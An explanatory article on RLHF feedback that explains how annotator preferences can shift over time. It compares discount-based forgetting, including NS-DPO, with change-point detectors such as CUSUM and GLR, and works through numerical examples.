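# Detecting abrupt and gradual shifts in the human feedback used to train AI

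## How human feedback trains a model, and how it can shift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. This teaches it grammar and many facts but does not make it helpful or safe, and nobody has found a formula for a good answer. Developers therefore pay people to judge the model's answers, then train the model towards answers those people would favour. The judging goes on for weeks or months, during which the people, their instructions or their opinions can change. To allow for this, developers can give judgments less weight as they age, or run a statistical test for a change and act when the test signals one.

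### Learning from comparisons

The usual unit of feedback is the pairwise comparison. An annotator, or rater, reads a prompt and two answers, and records which answer is better. This recorded choice is called a label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to many chatbots. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer.

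Comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one, so developers can collect many labels. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking yielded six to 36 comparisons. Meta gathered over a million comparisons, in weekly batches, for the models that *Llama 2* (2023) describes. Companies often buy this work from vendors. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a typical contract runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. The labels form a feedback stream, ordered in time, but standard training methods don't use that order.

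Annotators often disagree. Two of the labellers who produced training data for Ouyang and colleagues would pick the same answer about 73% of the time. A method that learns from comparisons therefore needs a rule that links the quality of two answers to the chance that a person will choose one of them. The most common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, r, and sets

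P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Adding 10 to every score would leave these predictions unchanged, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons measure only differences in score, not absolute quality.

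A reward model is a program, usually a language model with a new final layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns the score. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the annotator chose. If annotators chose answer A over answer B in 60% of comparisons, the average penalty is smallest when the reward model gives A a probability of 60%, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.41 in score. In the last stage, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A second penalty, weighted by β, keeps the language model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

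Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that the last stage has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the earlier model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives an answer's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term for the rescaling. That term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula then gives the chance of each recorded choice in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and training can maximise that chance directly.

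### The assumption of fixed preferences

Neither route accounts for when a preference was recorded. Rafailov and colleagues assume a static dataset of comparisons that all come from one distribution of preferences, and the scores in the formula do not vary with time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that these methods treat changes in preferences as label noise. The methods also give outdated labels as much weight as current ones.

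Suppose annotators choose between a cautious answer and a bolder one on one type of question, and 60% of their labels favour the cautious answer. A change in how they judge then raises that share to 66%. The shift is abrupt if it is complete within a few labels or one batch, and gradual if it extends over many labels or batches, for example if the share rises by 0.6 of a percentage point per 1,000 labels over 10,000 labels.

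Suppose a training team pools 10,000 labels. About 63% of them will favour the cautious answer, whether the jump falls in the middle of the pool or the rise stretches evenly across it. A reward model that fits either pool well will predict a share of 63%, which is higher than the old share and lower than the current one. The evidence of a shift is in the order of the labels, so shuffling the pool makes it almost indistinguishable from 10,000 labels with a constant share of 63%.

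The last stage of training can magnify a six-point difference, even though a majority favours the cautious answer throughout. In the exact solution that DPO builds on, training multiplies the odds of the cautious answer against the bolder one by exp(lead/β). With β at 0.1, the value Son and colleagues used in their language-model experiments, a 60% share multiplies the odds by about 58 and a 66% share by about 760. Training in practice usually stops short of the exact solution, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

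Such changes can average out in a large dataset, but not always, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). If each annotator's condition varies independently and moves their judgments around a stable preference, the effect is noise that fades as labels accumulate. If one condition is common for a long stretch and pushes judgments the same way, more labels will not remove its effect. The paper is about strain and distress among annotators, and it offers a hypothesis and an audit plan but no measurements. The statistical point seems sound for any lasting cause.

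### Five causes of a shift

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue, demographics and interface design as influences on human judgments. For labels that arrive over time, separating five causes of change is useful because a team that knows the cause will often know what to do.

Feedback can shift when the annotators change. Ouyang and colleagues roughly estimated how much this matters by splitting their labellers into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The gap is small, but all the labellers had passed the same screening test, and a new vendor might well bring a larger gap. *Llama 2* mentions markedly different results from different vendors, though this concerned example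 answers that annotators wrote themselves.

The guidelines given to labellers may differ. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions carefully could choose opposite answers to the same prompt. Guidelines also change during a project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta revised its questions to annotators as its chat models gained features such as image generation, while keeping two core questions constant.

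A person's judgments can change with tiredness or practice even when the guidelines stay the same. Rater drift is a change over time in how severely or accurately a person judges comparable work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines CIFAR-10H, a collection of image labels from 2,571 crowd workers, and identifies 18 workers, fewer than 1% of the total, whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of a session to the second. Of three workers chosen for closer study, one declined abruptly and two more gradually. Tiredness may explain these declines, but the cause can't be determined from the records. Labeling images also differs from choosing between two chatbot replies, which often has no right answer.

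During normal development, the prompts or the model's outputs can change while people judge exactly as before. Meta made its prompts more complex after each round of training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and every improvement in a model changes the answers that annotators see. Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone "virtual drift" and a change in how people judge a given input "real drift". The two can occur together. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues note in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) that detecting real drift typically requires labels, whereas virtual drift can be detected from the inputs alone.

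A team that looks only at totals can easily mistake virtual drift for real drift. In the invented figures below, annotators favour the cautious answer on 80% of medical prompts and 40% of travel prompts in both January and June, and only the mix of prompts changes.

| Type of prompt | Share favouring the cautious answer, both months | January labels | January labels for the cautious answer | June labels | June labels for the cautious answer |
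|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 80% | 500 | 400 | 650 | 520 |
| Travel | 40% | 500 | 200 | 350 | 140 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 660 (66%) |

The total rises from 60% to 66% although nobody has changed their mind. The team can find out why by calculating the share within each type of prompt. This is harder when the prompts or answers change within a type. For example, the medical questions in June may be more serious, or a newer model may write better cautious answers. To rule this out, a team can use anchor items, a fixed set that people judge again at intervals. If judgments of the anchor items change, the cause cannot be a change in the items.

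The remaining cause is a value shift, a real change in what people want from the model. Son and colleagues write that preferences can change because of new information, changes in the population being asked, and social influence. A change in the population belongs with the change of annotators above, since each person may still want the same thing. New information is a borderline case. "Jacob Zuma" was a correct answer to the PRISM question in January 2018 and a wrong one by March, but people presumably wanted the current president's name in both months.

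Even a new answer from the same person to the same question is weak evidence that their values have changed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 cases in PRISM in which one person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. It attributed 25 cases to the absence of any real preference, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to measurement faults and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same simple greeting and routine reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The classification involves judgment, and the sample contains only inconsistent scores, so it cannot be used to estimate how common genuine preferences are in feedback as a whole. Still, the findings suggest ruling out absent preferences, on-the-spot opinions and measurement faults before concluding that people want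 something new.

The speed of a shift gives some hint of its cause. New vendors and new guidelines tend to start on a particular date, whereas tiredness and changes of opinion tend to build up gradually. But a company can phase in a vendor over several months, and one news story can change opinion overnight.

### Two ways to respond

Methods for handling data that changes fall into two families, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) calls passive and active. Passive methods update a model continuously without testing for change. Active methods monitor the data and adapt the model when a test finds a change.

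The passive approach to shifts in human feedback is smooth forgetting, which gives older feedback less weight on a fixed schedule. Each later step usually multiplies a label's weight by a discount factor (γ) just below 1. A cruder method, the sliding window, uses only the most recent labels. Meta did something similar in part of Llama 3's training. It used only the latest batches of preference data for DPO, but trained the reward model on all the data available. Forgetting doesn't require deciding whether a shift has occurred, but it also discards good information during the long periods when judgments are stable.

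The active approach uses a change-point detector, which continuously tests the feedback and raises an alarm when new data no longer resemble earlier data. The team can then discard the data from before the change and restart learning. Every label keeps its full weight until the restart.

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and the time between false alarms is the average number of labels a detector processes in a stable stream before raising one. The detection delay is the number of labels between the start of a shift and the alarm. Improving one of these measures generally worsens the other. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated series whose average rises after observation 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to notice by eye. The detector keeps a running tally of the evidence for a change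 and raises an alarm when the tally reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 2, it raises an alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would detect the change sooner, but it produces a false alarm at observation 112. These results come from a single simulated series, so 60 may not be a typical delay. The size of the change is realistic for human feedback, though, since a rise from 60% to 66% is about 0.12 of the standard deviation of a single label.

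Power is the chance that a test with a given amount of data detects a real shift of a given size, and it is low when there are few labels. If the share of labels favoring the cautious answer is still 60%, a batch of 100 will contain 66 or more of them about one time in eight by chance. A test strict enough not to flag a batch with 66 would also miss more than half of the batches from a stream that had truly shifted to 66%. In a batch of 1,000 labels, the same six-point difference is easy to distinguish from chance.

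Gradual shifts complicate the idea of delay. In the example, an alarm 5,000 labels after the rise begins has a delay of 5,000, although the share has moved only three points by then. Cerqueira and colleagues accept any alarm during the transition as correct and set their deadline relative to the end of the transition, so an alarm at label 9,900 of the rise would still count as correct.

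## How smooth forgetting works

A team that uses smooth forgetting has to decide how quickly old labels lose their weight. For example, if the team is estimating the share of labels that favour the cautious answer, fast forgetting makes the estimate noisy because it depends on few labels, while slow forgetting means it still reflects how people judged before a shift. The size of both errors can be worked out with simple algebra.

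### The discounted average

Let x be 1 when an annotator favours the cautious answer and 0 otherwise. After each label, the estimate m moves slightly towards x:

new m = γ × old m + (1 − γ) × x

Repeating this rule gives the latest label a weight of 1 − γ and the label j places back a weight of (1 − γ)γ^j. In a long stream the weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.999, the latest label has a weight of 0.001 and the label 1,000 places back has about 0.00037. Roberts introduced the method to quality control in a 1959 article, according to Montana State University's course notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*.

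The notes also derive the sampling error, which is the part of the error due to chance. If labels are independent, each one contributes its variance, σ², multiplied by the square of its weight. The squared weights form a geometric series, so in a long stream the variance of m is

σ²(1 − γ)²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²(1 − γ)² / (1 − γ²) = σ²(1 − γ) / (1 + γ)

When 60% of labels favour the cautious answer, σ² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With γ = 0.999, the variance of m is then about 0.00012, and its square root, the sampling error, is about 0.011. The estimate is typically off by about one percentage point even if nobody's judgment has changed. The true error is probably somewhat higher, because the same annotators produce many of the labels in a batch, so the labels are not fully independent.

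A plain average of N labels has a variance of σ²/N, which equals the variance of the discounted average when N = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). This N is the effective sample size, 1,999 here. *Multivariate Normality test for colored data* (2022) defines it the same way, as the length of the sliding window with equal variance, and approximates it as 2/(1 − γ). *CHASM* (2026), which presents a method for detecting changes in how variables depend on one another, instead uses 1/(1 − γ), or 1,000 labels for the same γ.

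If the share jumps by δ, the labels from before the jump still have a total weight of γ^k after k further labels, so the estimate is off by δγ^k on average. For the jump from 60% to 66%, δ is 0.06. With γ = 0.999, half of the error remains after about 690 labels, and the error stays above the sampling error of 0.011 for about 1,700 labels.

If the share instead rises by s with every label, then j labels ago it was lower by sj. The weighted average age of the labels is γ/(1 − γ), so the estimate settles at a steady lag of sγ/(1 − γ) below the current share. In the gradual example the share rises by 0.06 over 10,000 labels, so s is 0.000006 and the lag is 0.006. That is about half the sampling error, so a team would have trouble noticing it in the estimate. The same six-point change causes a larger but temporary error when it happens abruptly.

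A sliding window of w labels behaves much like the discounted average. Under a steady slope, its lag is s(w − 1)/2. Choosing w = 1,999 to match the sampling error gives a lag of 999s, the same as the discounted average, and the lags also match for any other γ when w is chosen this way. The two methods differ only after a jump. With 1,000 labels since the jump, the window is off by 0.030 and the discounted average by 0.022. Their errors are equal at about 1,600 labels. After 1,999, the last old label drops out and the window has no error left, while the discounted average is still off by 0.008. The team must also store which labels are in the window, but this hardly matters for a company that keeps all its feedback anyway.

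### Choosing the discount factor

For the gradual shift, the best γ is the one that minimises the variance plus the square of the lag. When γ is close to 1, the variance is about σ²(1 − γ)/2 and the squared lag about s²/(1 − γ)². Their sum is smallest when

1 − γ = (4s²/σ²)^(1/3)

With s = 0.000006 and σ² = 0.24, this gives γ ≈ 0.9992. The combined error in the table is √(variance + lag²) at the end of the 10,000-label rise.

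| γ | Effective sample size | Sampling error | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.0347 | 0.0006 | 0.0347 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 0.0110 | 0.0060 | 0.0125 |
| 0.9992 | 2,499 | 0.0098 | 0.0075 | 0.0123 |
| 0.9999 | 19,999 | 0.0035 | 0.0379 | 0.0381 |

A value of 1 − γ close to the best one barely increases the error, but one that is ten times too large or too small roughly triples it. The formula for the best γ contains the slope s, which is most of what a team wants to find out. If the share rose ten times as fast, the best γ would be about 0.996. If it rose a tenth as fast, the best γ would be about 0.9998, and if it did not change at all, the best choice would be not to forget.

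No single γ is best for an abrupt shift. Before the jump, γ should be as close to 1 as possible. The same kind of calculation gives a best γ of about 0.998 for an estimate made 1,000 labels after the jump, and about 0.9994 for one made 5,000 labels after it. *Measuring the functional connectome "on-the-fly"* (2015), a study of brain scans, points out that any fixed window or discount factor implies an assumption about the speed of change, and that the best value depends on how close the data are to a change point. A team that knew the date of the jump could drop the labels from before it.

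In practice, people guess the forgetting rate. *Distribution-Free One-Pass Learning* (2017) recommends setting it to one divided by the length of time the data stay roughly stable, and inferring that length from knowledge of the field. For human feedback, the length of a vendor's contract might be a reasonable starting point, though it would help less with tired raters or changing opinion, which don't follow a contract.

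Another option is to adjust the discount factor based on the data. The method in *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) compares each observation with a weighted summary of the past. The factor stays near 1 while the two agree, drops soon after a change, and then rises again. This removes the need to guess a fixed value, but because the method checks for change, it is closer to detection than to forgetting on a schedule.

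### Discounting in preference training

The same weights can go into the training of a language model. Son and colleagues do this in non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), a modified form of DPO. They start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's score can change over time, and train the model to match the scores at the present time step, T. If an annotator chose answer A over answer B at time step t, that comparison adds the penalty

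γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log P)

where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])). Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from the earlier model. The P term is ordinary DPO, and the only addition is the discount in front. Comparisons from the latest time step count in full, and as γ approaches 1 the method turns back into DPO. The labels need dates, but the extra computation is negligible.

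If the data consisted of one pair of answers judged many times, this loss would be lowest when P equalled the discounted share calculated above. Real training spreads the labels over thousands of prompts, so each prompt has far fewer than 1,999 effective labels. The discount also applies per time step, not per label. Son and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in some experiments with about 100 labels per step, equivalent to about 0.9995 per label.

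They also prove a bound on the method's regret: the difference in expected reward, under current preferences, between the best possible model and the trained one. The proof covers a simplified type of model in which the log-probability of an answer is, up to rescaling, a weighted sum of d features. It assumes that every time step has a similar number of labels, so that the total number of labels, n, grows in proportion to T. It also limits how much preferences can move. The best weights for one time step may differ from those for the next, but the sizes of all these differences must add up to no more than B, the variation budget. With

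γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

the regret is at most of order d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

With fixed preferences, standard methods have a bound of order n^(−1/2). Halving that bound takes four times as many labels, whereas halving the NS-DPO bound takes 16 times as many. The NS-DPO bound's exponent of −1/4 may partly reflect the choice of γ. The proof separates a learning error, due to limited data, from a tracking error, due to drift. In the resulting inequality, the learning term grows with √(1 − γ) and the tracking term with (B/T)/(1 − γ), as the sampling error and the lag do for the simple average. Balancing the two terms would make 1 − γ proportional to (B/T)^(2/3), the same power of the slope as in the formula for the best γ above. With d and B fixed, that choice of γ seems to give a bound of order n^(−1/3).

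Each bound shrinks only if the budget B grows slowly enough. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, B is proportional to n, and the published bound rises as labels accumulate. This makes sense because old labels do not help track preferences that keep changing.

### Why a known budget matters

The budget limits the total movement but not its timing. In the running example, the cautious answer's lead in score grows from about 0.41 to 0.66, whether it jumps or drifts. Both shifts therefore use the same budget, and the formula gives the same γ for both. This helps a team that doesn't know what kind of shift to expect.

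Son and colleagues assume, however, that B is a known constant. Quadrupling B doubles 1 − γ, so a team that sets B too low will forget too slowly and lag behind, and one that sets it too high will discard labels it needed. In a real feedback stream, nobody knows beforehand how far preferences will move. In one of the language-model experiments, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change they had simulated. Their other simulations are somewhat reassuring, since accuracy barely depended on γ over a wide range.

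*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) examines how much a learner loses by not knowing the budget in a related problem, where it repeatedly picks one of A options and observes its reward. In noise-free cases where one option improves, a single strategy that tries to match the best achievable rate for every possible budget loses at least order (T/A)^(1/4) over T rounds. An option can improve while the learner isn't observing it, but checking too often is wasteful if nothing has changed. Human labels are noisy, so this result doesn't carry over directly.

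### Other measures of change

Theorists have proposed several other measures of change for dueling bandits, a simplified model of learning from comparisons. In each of T rounds, a learner picks two of K options and observes which one wins. Each option in a pair has some probability of beating the other, and these probabilities may change between rounds. The regret in a round is the current best option's average probability of beating the two chosen options, minus 50%. A guarantee is useful if it ensures that total regret grows more slowly than T, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

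Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, measure change in two ways. The number of switches, S, counts the rounds in which any probability changes, even slightly. Total variation, V, adds up the largest change in any probability from each round to the next. Their algorithm keeps a weight for every option and, after each round, gives every option a small share of the total weight, so an option that has lost for a long time can recover quickly if people start to prefer it. The regret is at most of order √(SKT) or V^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. But setting the algorithm's learning rate requires knowing S or V. If S is unknown, the first bound worsens to S√(KT).

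Both measures count changes that don't affect which option is best. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, give an example with three options. In every round, one option has a 55% chance of beating each of the others, while the other two take turns beating each other with certainty. The probabilities change every round, but the best option stays the same. They prove a regret bound of order K√((C + 1)T), where C is the number of times the best option changes, and the learner doesn't need to know C.

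Their algorithm does this by eliminating options that have lost too much against some other option, retrying eliminated options at random times, and restarting when no good option is left. This is closer to detection than to smooth forgetting, and it works because the learner can choose what to compare. A team that receives finished labels from a vendor cannot choose the comparisons unless it sends items back for another judgment, as it would with anchor items.

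*When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) studies a still narrower count, L, of only the significant shifts. A shift is significant once every option has had a stretch of rounds in which it did badly, so that no single choice would have been safe throughout. Suk and Agarwal show that a guarantee in terms of L is impossible in general. In their counterexample, a coin toss in each round decides whether option 1 is certain to beat option 3 or certain to lose to it. Option 2 is always nearly as good as the current winner, so choosing it every time would be safe. But averaged over the coin tosses, every comparison comes out 50-50, so no amount of data reveals which option is safe. For any algorithm, there is a problem of this kind in which its regret is at least T/8, even though L is zero.

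A guarantee of order √(K(L + 1)T) is possible if preferences meet two conditions. Whenever A beats B and B beats C, A's margin over C must be at least as large as either of those two margins and no larger than their sum. Kleine Buening and Saha note that both conditions hold for models that derive preferences symmetrically from a score for each option, such as the Bradley-Terry model. Real annotators' preferences might not meet them, particularly when a pool combines people with different tastes.

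For the running example, with two options and 10,000 labels during the rise, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Abrupt shift | Gradual shift | Order of the regret guarantee | Must the learner know the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches (S) | 1 | 10,000 | √(SKT) | Yes |
| Total variation (V) | 0.06 | 0.06 | V^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Changes of the best option (C) | 0 | 0 | K√((C + 1)T) | No |
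| Significant shifts (L) | 0 | 0 | √(K(L + 1)T), for consistent preferences | No |

Counting switches makes the gradual shift look hopeless, because √(SKT) is then larger than T. Total variation treats the two shifts alike, as the NS-DPO budget does. Measures based on the best option show no change in either case, since most annotators favour the cautious answer throughout. That suits a learner that only has to pick the best option, but it is less appropriate for RLHF, where the size of the best option's lead also affects the trained model. The guarantees that do not require advance knowledge are therefore less relevant to training a language model.

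The guarantees also depend on how the best option is defined. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) ranks options by their weighted average chance of beating the others. Under this definition, regret is at least of order V^(1/4)K^(1/2)T^(3/4) unless the total variation V is very small, so it grows faster with T than under Saha and Gupta's definition.

### What forgetting cannot do

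When judgments are stable, forgetting only discards information, a point *Incremental Roseland* (2026) makes about discount factors for streaming data. With γ = 0.999, the sampling error stays at 0.011 however long the stream becomes. A plain average of 100,000 stable labels would have an error of about 0.0015, a seventh as large. The discounted average is only as precise as a plain average of 1,999 labels, so the team in effect uses 2% of the 100,000 labels it paid for.

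The same waste occurs when only some preferences change. A person who starts to want longer answers probably still wants accurate ones, but a uniform discount weakens the evidence for both. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes forgetting selectively. Its system chooses among answers from 21 language models for each user and predicts how the user will rate its choice. When a prediction is worse than usual for that user, the system becomes less certain about the features of that answer but not about other features. With simulated changes in the preferences of PRISM users, it did 3 to 10 points better than sliding windows and discounting. The system picks answers and does not retrain the language models, so the result shows that uniform forgetting can hurt performance but not how to avoid this in RLHF.

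Smooth forgetting also doesn't alert the team to a shift. Long after the jump, the discounted average is close to 66%, as it would be if the share had always been 66%, so the team has no date to compare with its records of vendors and guidelines, and no prompt to ask why the labels changed. Recent labels are not always better than older ones. If the latest 1,000 labels come from tired raters or from a vendor that misread the guidelines, they hold 63% of the weight at γ = 0.999, compared with 10% in a plain average of 10,000 labels. Forgetting then moves the model towards the faulty labels faster than ordinary training would. To get a warning, the team would have to set limits on how far the average may move before someone investigates, as in Roberts's charts, which would turn the average into a change-point detector.

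## How change-point detection works, and what it costs in data and false alarms

Change-point detectors depend on the order of the labels. A team can usually recover that order because preference data often come with timestamps, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note. In *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift*, Srivastava and Wu found that EWMA charts like Roberts's are less efficient than the other two procedures when a shift is abrupt. Page introduced CUSUM, the cumulative-sum test, in 1954, and a team can calculate by hand how many labels it needs to detect a shift.

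### The cumulative-sum test

CUSUM compares two explanations of the labels: the share favouring the cautious answer is still 60%, or it has risen to 66%. A label for the cautious answer is 0.66/0.60 = 1.1 times as probable under the second explanation as under the first. A label for the bolder answer is 0.34/0.40 = 0.85 times as probable. These numbers are likelihood ratios, and their logarithms, about +0.095 and −0.163, measure how much each label counts for or against a shift. The test adds them up in a tally:

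new tally = max(0, old tally + log-likelihood ratio of the latest label)

It raises an alarm when the tally reaches a threshold. According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), this is equivalent to considering every possible starting point for the shift, calculating how much better 66% fits the labels since then, and keeping the largest result. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that a negative sum only means that recent data look normal, so the tally stops at zero. Without the reset, months of stable labels would push the tally far below zero, and a real shift would have to bring it back up before triggering an alarm.

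While the share is 60%, the tally loses 0.0078 per label on average, so it stays close to zero. After a jump to 66% it gains an average of

D = 0.66 × ln(0.66/0.60) + 0.34 × ln(0.34/0.40) ≈ 0.00765

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish one distribution from another. This tally detects only a rise, so the team would run a second one to detect a fall, tuned to 54%, for example.

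Lorden gave the problem its standard form in 1971. He set a minimum for the average number of labels between false alarms, then looked for the detector that met it with the shortest worst-case delay, whatever the date of the change and the labels before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, reports that he proved CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as the time between false alarms grows. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) recounts that Moustakides later proved CUSUM solves Lorden's problem exactly. That proof assumes independent labels, an abrupt shift, and known shares before and after it. Feedback streams will often violate all three assumptions.

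### How long detection takes

Lorden also found how the best possible delay grows:

delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) / D

If the team accepts an average of one false alarm per 100,000 labels, the logarithm is 11.5 and the delay is 11.5/0.00765, or about 1,500 labels. Allowing only one per million labels would raise the delay only to about 1,800, because the delay grows with the logarithm. Small shifts take much longer to detect because D shrinks roughly with the square of the shift. A jump from 60% to 63% would take about 6,100 labels to detect, even with a CUSUM tuned to 63%.

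The gradual shift takes longer to detect because the tally tends to fall back to zero until the share passes about 63%. At a share of p, the tally changes on average by 0.095p − 0.163(1 − p) per label, which is positive only above that level. This level is the midpoint between the two shares, which corresponds to the usual advice, also given in Bourazas's slides, to subtract half the target shift from each observation. In the gradual example, the share reaches 63% after about 5,000 labels. The tally's average gain per label then grows as the share rises, and the tally reaches 11.5 after about 3,900 more labels, for a total delay of about 8,900.

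Both delays are first-order figures, meaning that they keep only the largest term of the exact answer, and in this example they are too high. The other detector that Srivastava and Wu preferred, the Shiryaev-Roberts test, helps to explain why. It starts at zero and adds up the evidence for every possible starting point instead of keeping only the largest:

new R = (1 + old R) × likelihood ratio of the latest label

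While the share is 60%, the likelihood ratio averages 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 1, so R grows by one per label on average. If the alarm sounds when R reaches 100,000, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 100,000 labels. The same minimum holds for CUSUM with a tally threshold of ln(100,000), or about 11.5, because whenever CUSUM's tally is above zero, its exponential is the largest term in R, so CUSUM can't sound an alarm before R reaches 100,000.

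The threshold is much higher than it needs to be. If we approximate the tally by a continuous random walk, the time between false alarms is more than 10 million labels. A threshold of about 6.5 would reduce that to the intended 100,000 and cut the delay for the abrupt shift to around 750 labels. The delay for the gradual shift would also fall, to perhaps 6,000 labels, judging by the control-chart results below. The formula is more useful for predicting how the delay changes with the size of the shift than for predicting the delay itself.

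### Shifts of unknown size

A team rarely knows beforehand that the share will move to 66%. If it rises only to 62%, a CUSUM tuned to 66% drifts downwards on average and may not raise an alarm for a very long time. If it rises to 64%, the same CUSUM has a first-order delay of about 4,600 labels, compared with 3,400 for one tuned to 64%.

The generalized likelihood ratio test (GLR) estimates the size of the shift from the data. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, describe a version for yes/no observations. After n labels it tries every split of the stream into a first part of s labels and a second part of n − s, and calculates

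s × kl(share in first part, overall share) + (n − s) × kl(share in second part, overall share)

Here kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)), the same divergence as D above. The result is large when two separate shares fit the stream much better than a single one. The test raises an alarm if the largest value over all splits reaches a threshold. In practice, Besson and colleagues recommend ln(n^(3/2)/δ), where δ is the tolerated probability of ever raising a false alarm. They proved that the false-alarm probability stays within δ for a higher threshold, which was stricter than necessary in simulations.

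Detection is substantially slower when neither share is known. Suppose 10,000 stable labels precede the jump to 66%, and δ is 5%. On average, the GLR reaches its threshold about 2,900 labels after the jump. For the gradual shift it takes roughly 11,400 labels, by which time the rise is over. If only 2,000 stable labels precede the jump, the GLR's average value never reaches the threshold, because 2,000 labels are too few to estimate the old share precisely enough. This test might therefore not protect a new project during its first weeks.

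The GLR test is otherwise a good default for abrupt shifts. *A generalized EWMA control chart and its comparison with the optimal EWMA* (Han and Tsung, 2004) compared four detectors in the limit of very rare false alarms. The likelihood-ratio chart performed best for every size of shift except the one the others were tuned for. *GLR Control Charts for Monitoring a Proportion* reports that a GLR chart for single yes/no observations performed better overall than its competitors, especially for small shifts. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in bandit algorithms, CUSUM and tests that compare two windows require advance knowledge of how large or how frequent the changes are, while GLR does not.

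The main practical drawback is computing time, since each new label requires a check of every earlier split. Besson and colleagues show that testing only some of the splits, or testing only after every few labels, preserves the false-alarm guarantee, though it may delay detection slightly. The Shiryaev-Roberts test also has a generalized form, which Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) compute in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* by adding up the exponentials of the GLR values for all splits. For both tests, the number of labels needed before and after the change grows with the noise divided by the square of the shift.

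Bayesian detectors start from a belief about how often shifts occur. Shiryaev solved the first such problem in 1963, as *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) notes, by assuming that a change has the same small probability, q, of starting at each observation. The odds that it has already happened then follow the rule

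new odds = (old odds + q) / (1 − q) × likelihood ratio of the latest label

Dividing the odds by q and letting q approach zero gives the Shiryaev-Roberts test. Online Bayesian methods extend the idea to repeated shifts by keeping a probability for every possible date of the latest change. Using q is convenient for human feedback because a team can raise it for the week a new vendor starts. But the false-alarm rate is only as accurate as the team's guess about q, and nobody has a reliable figure for how often annotators' opinions change.

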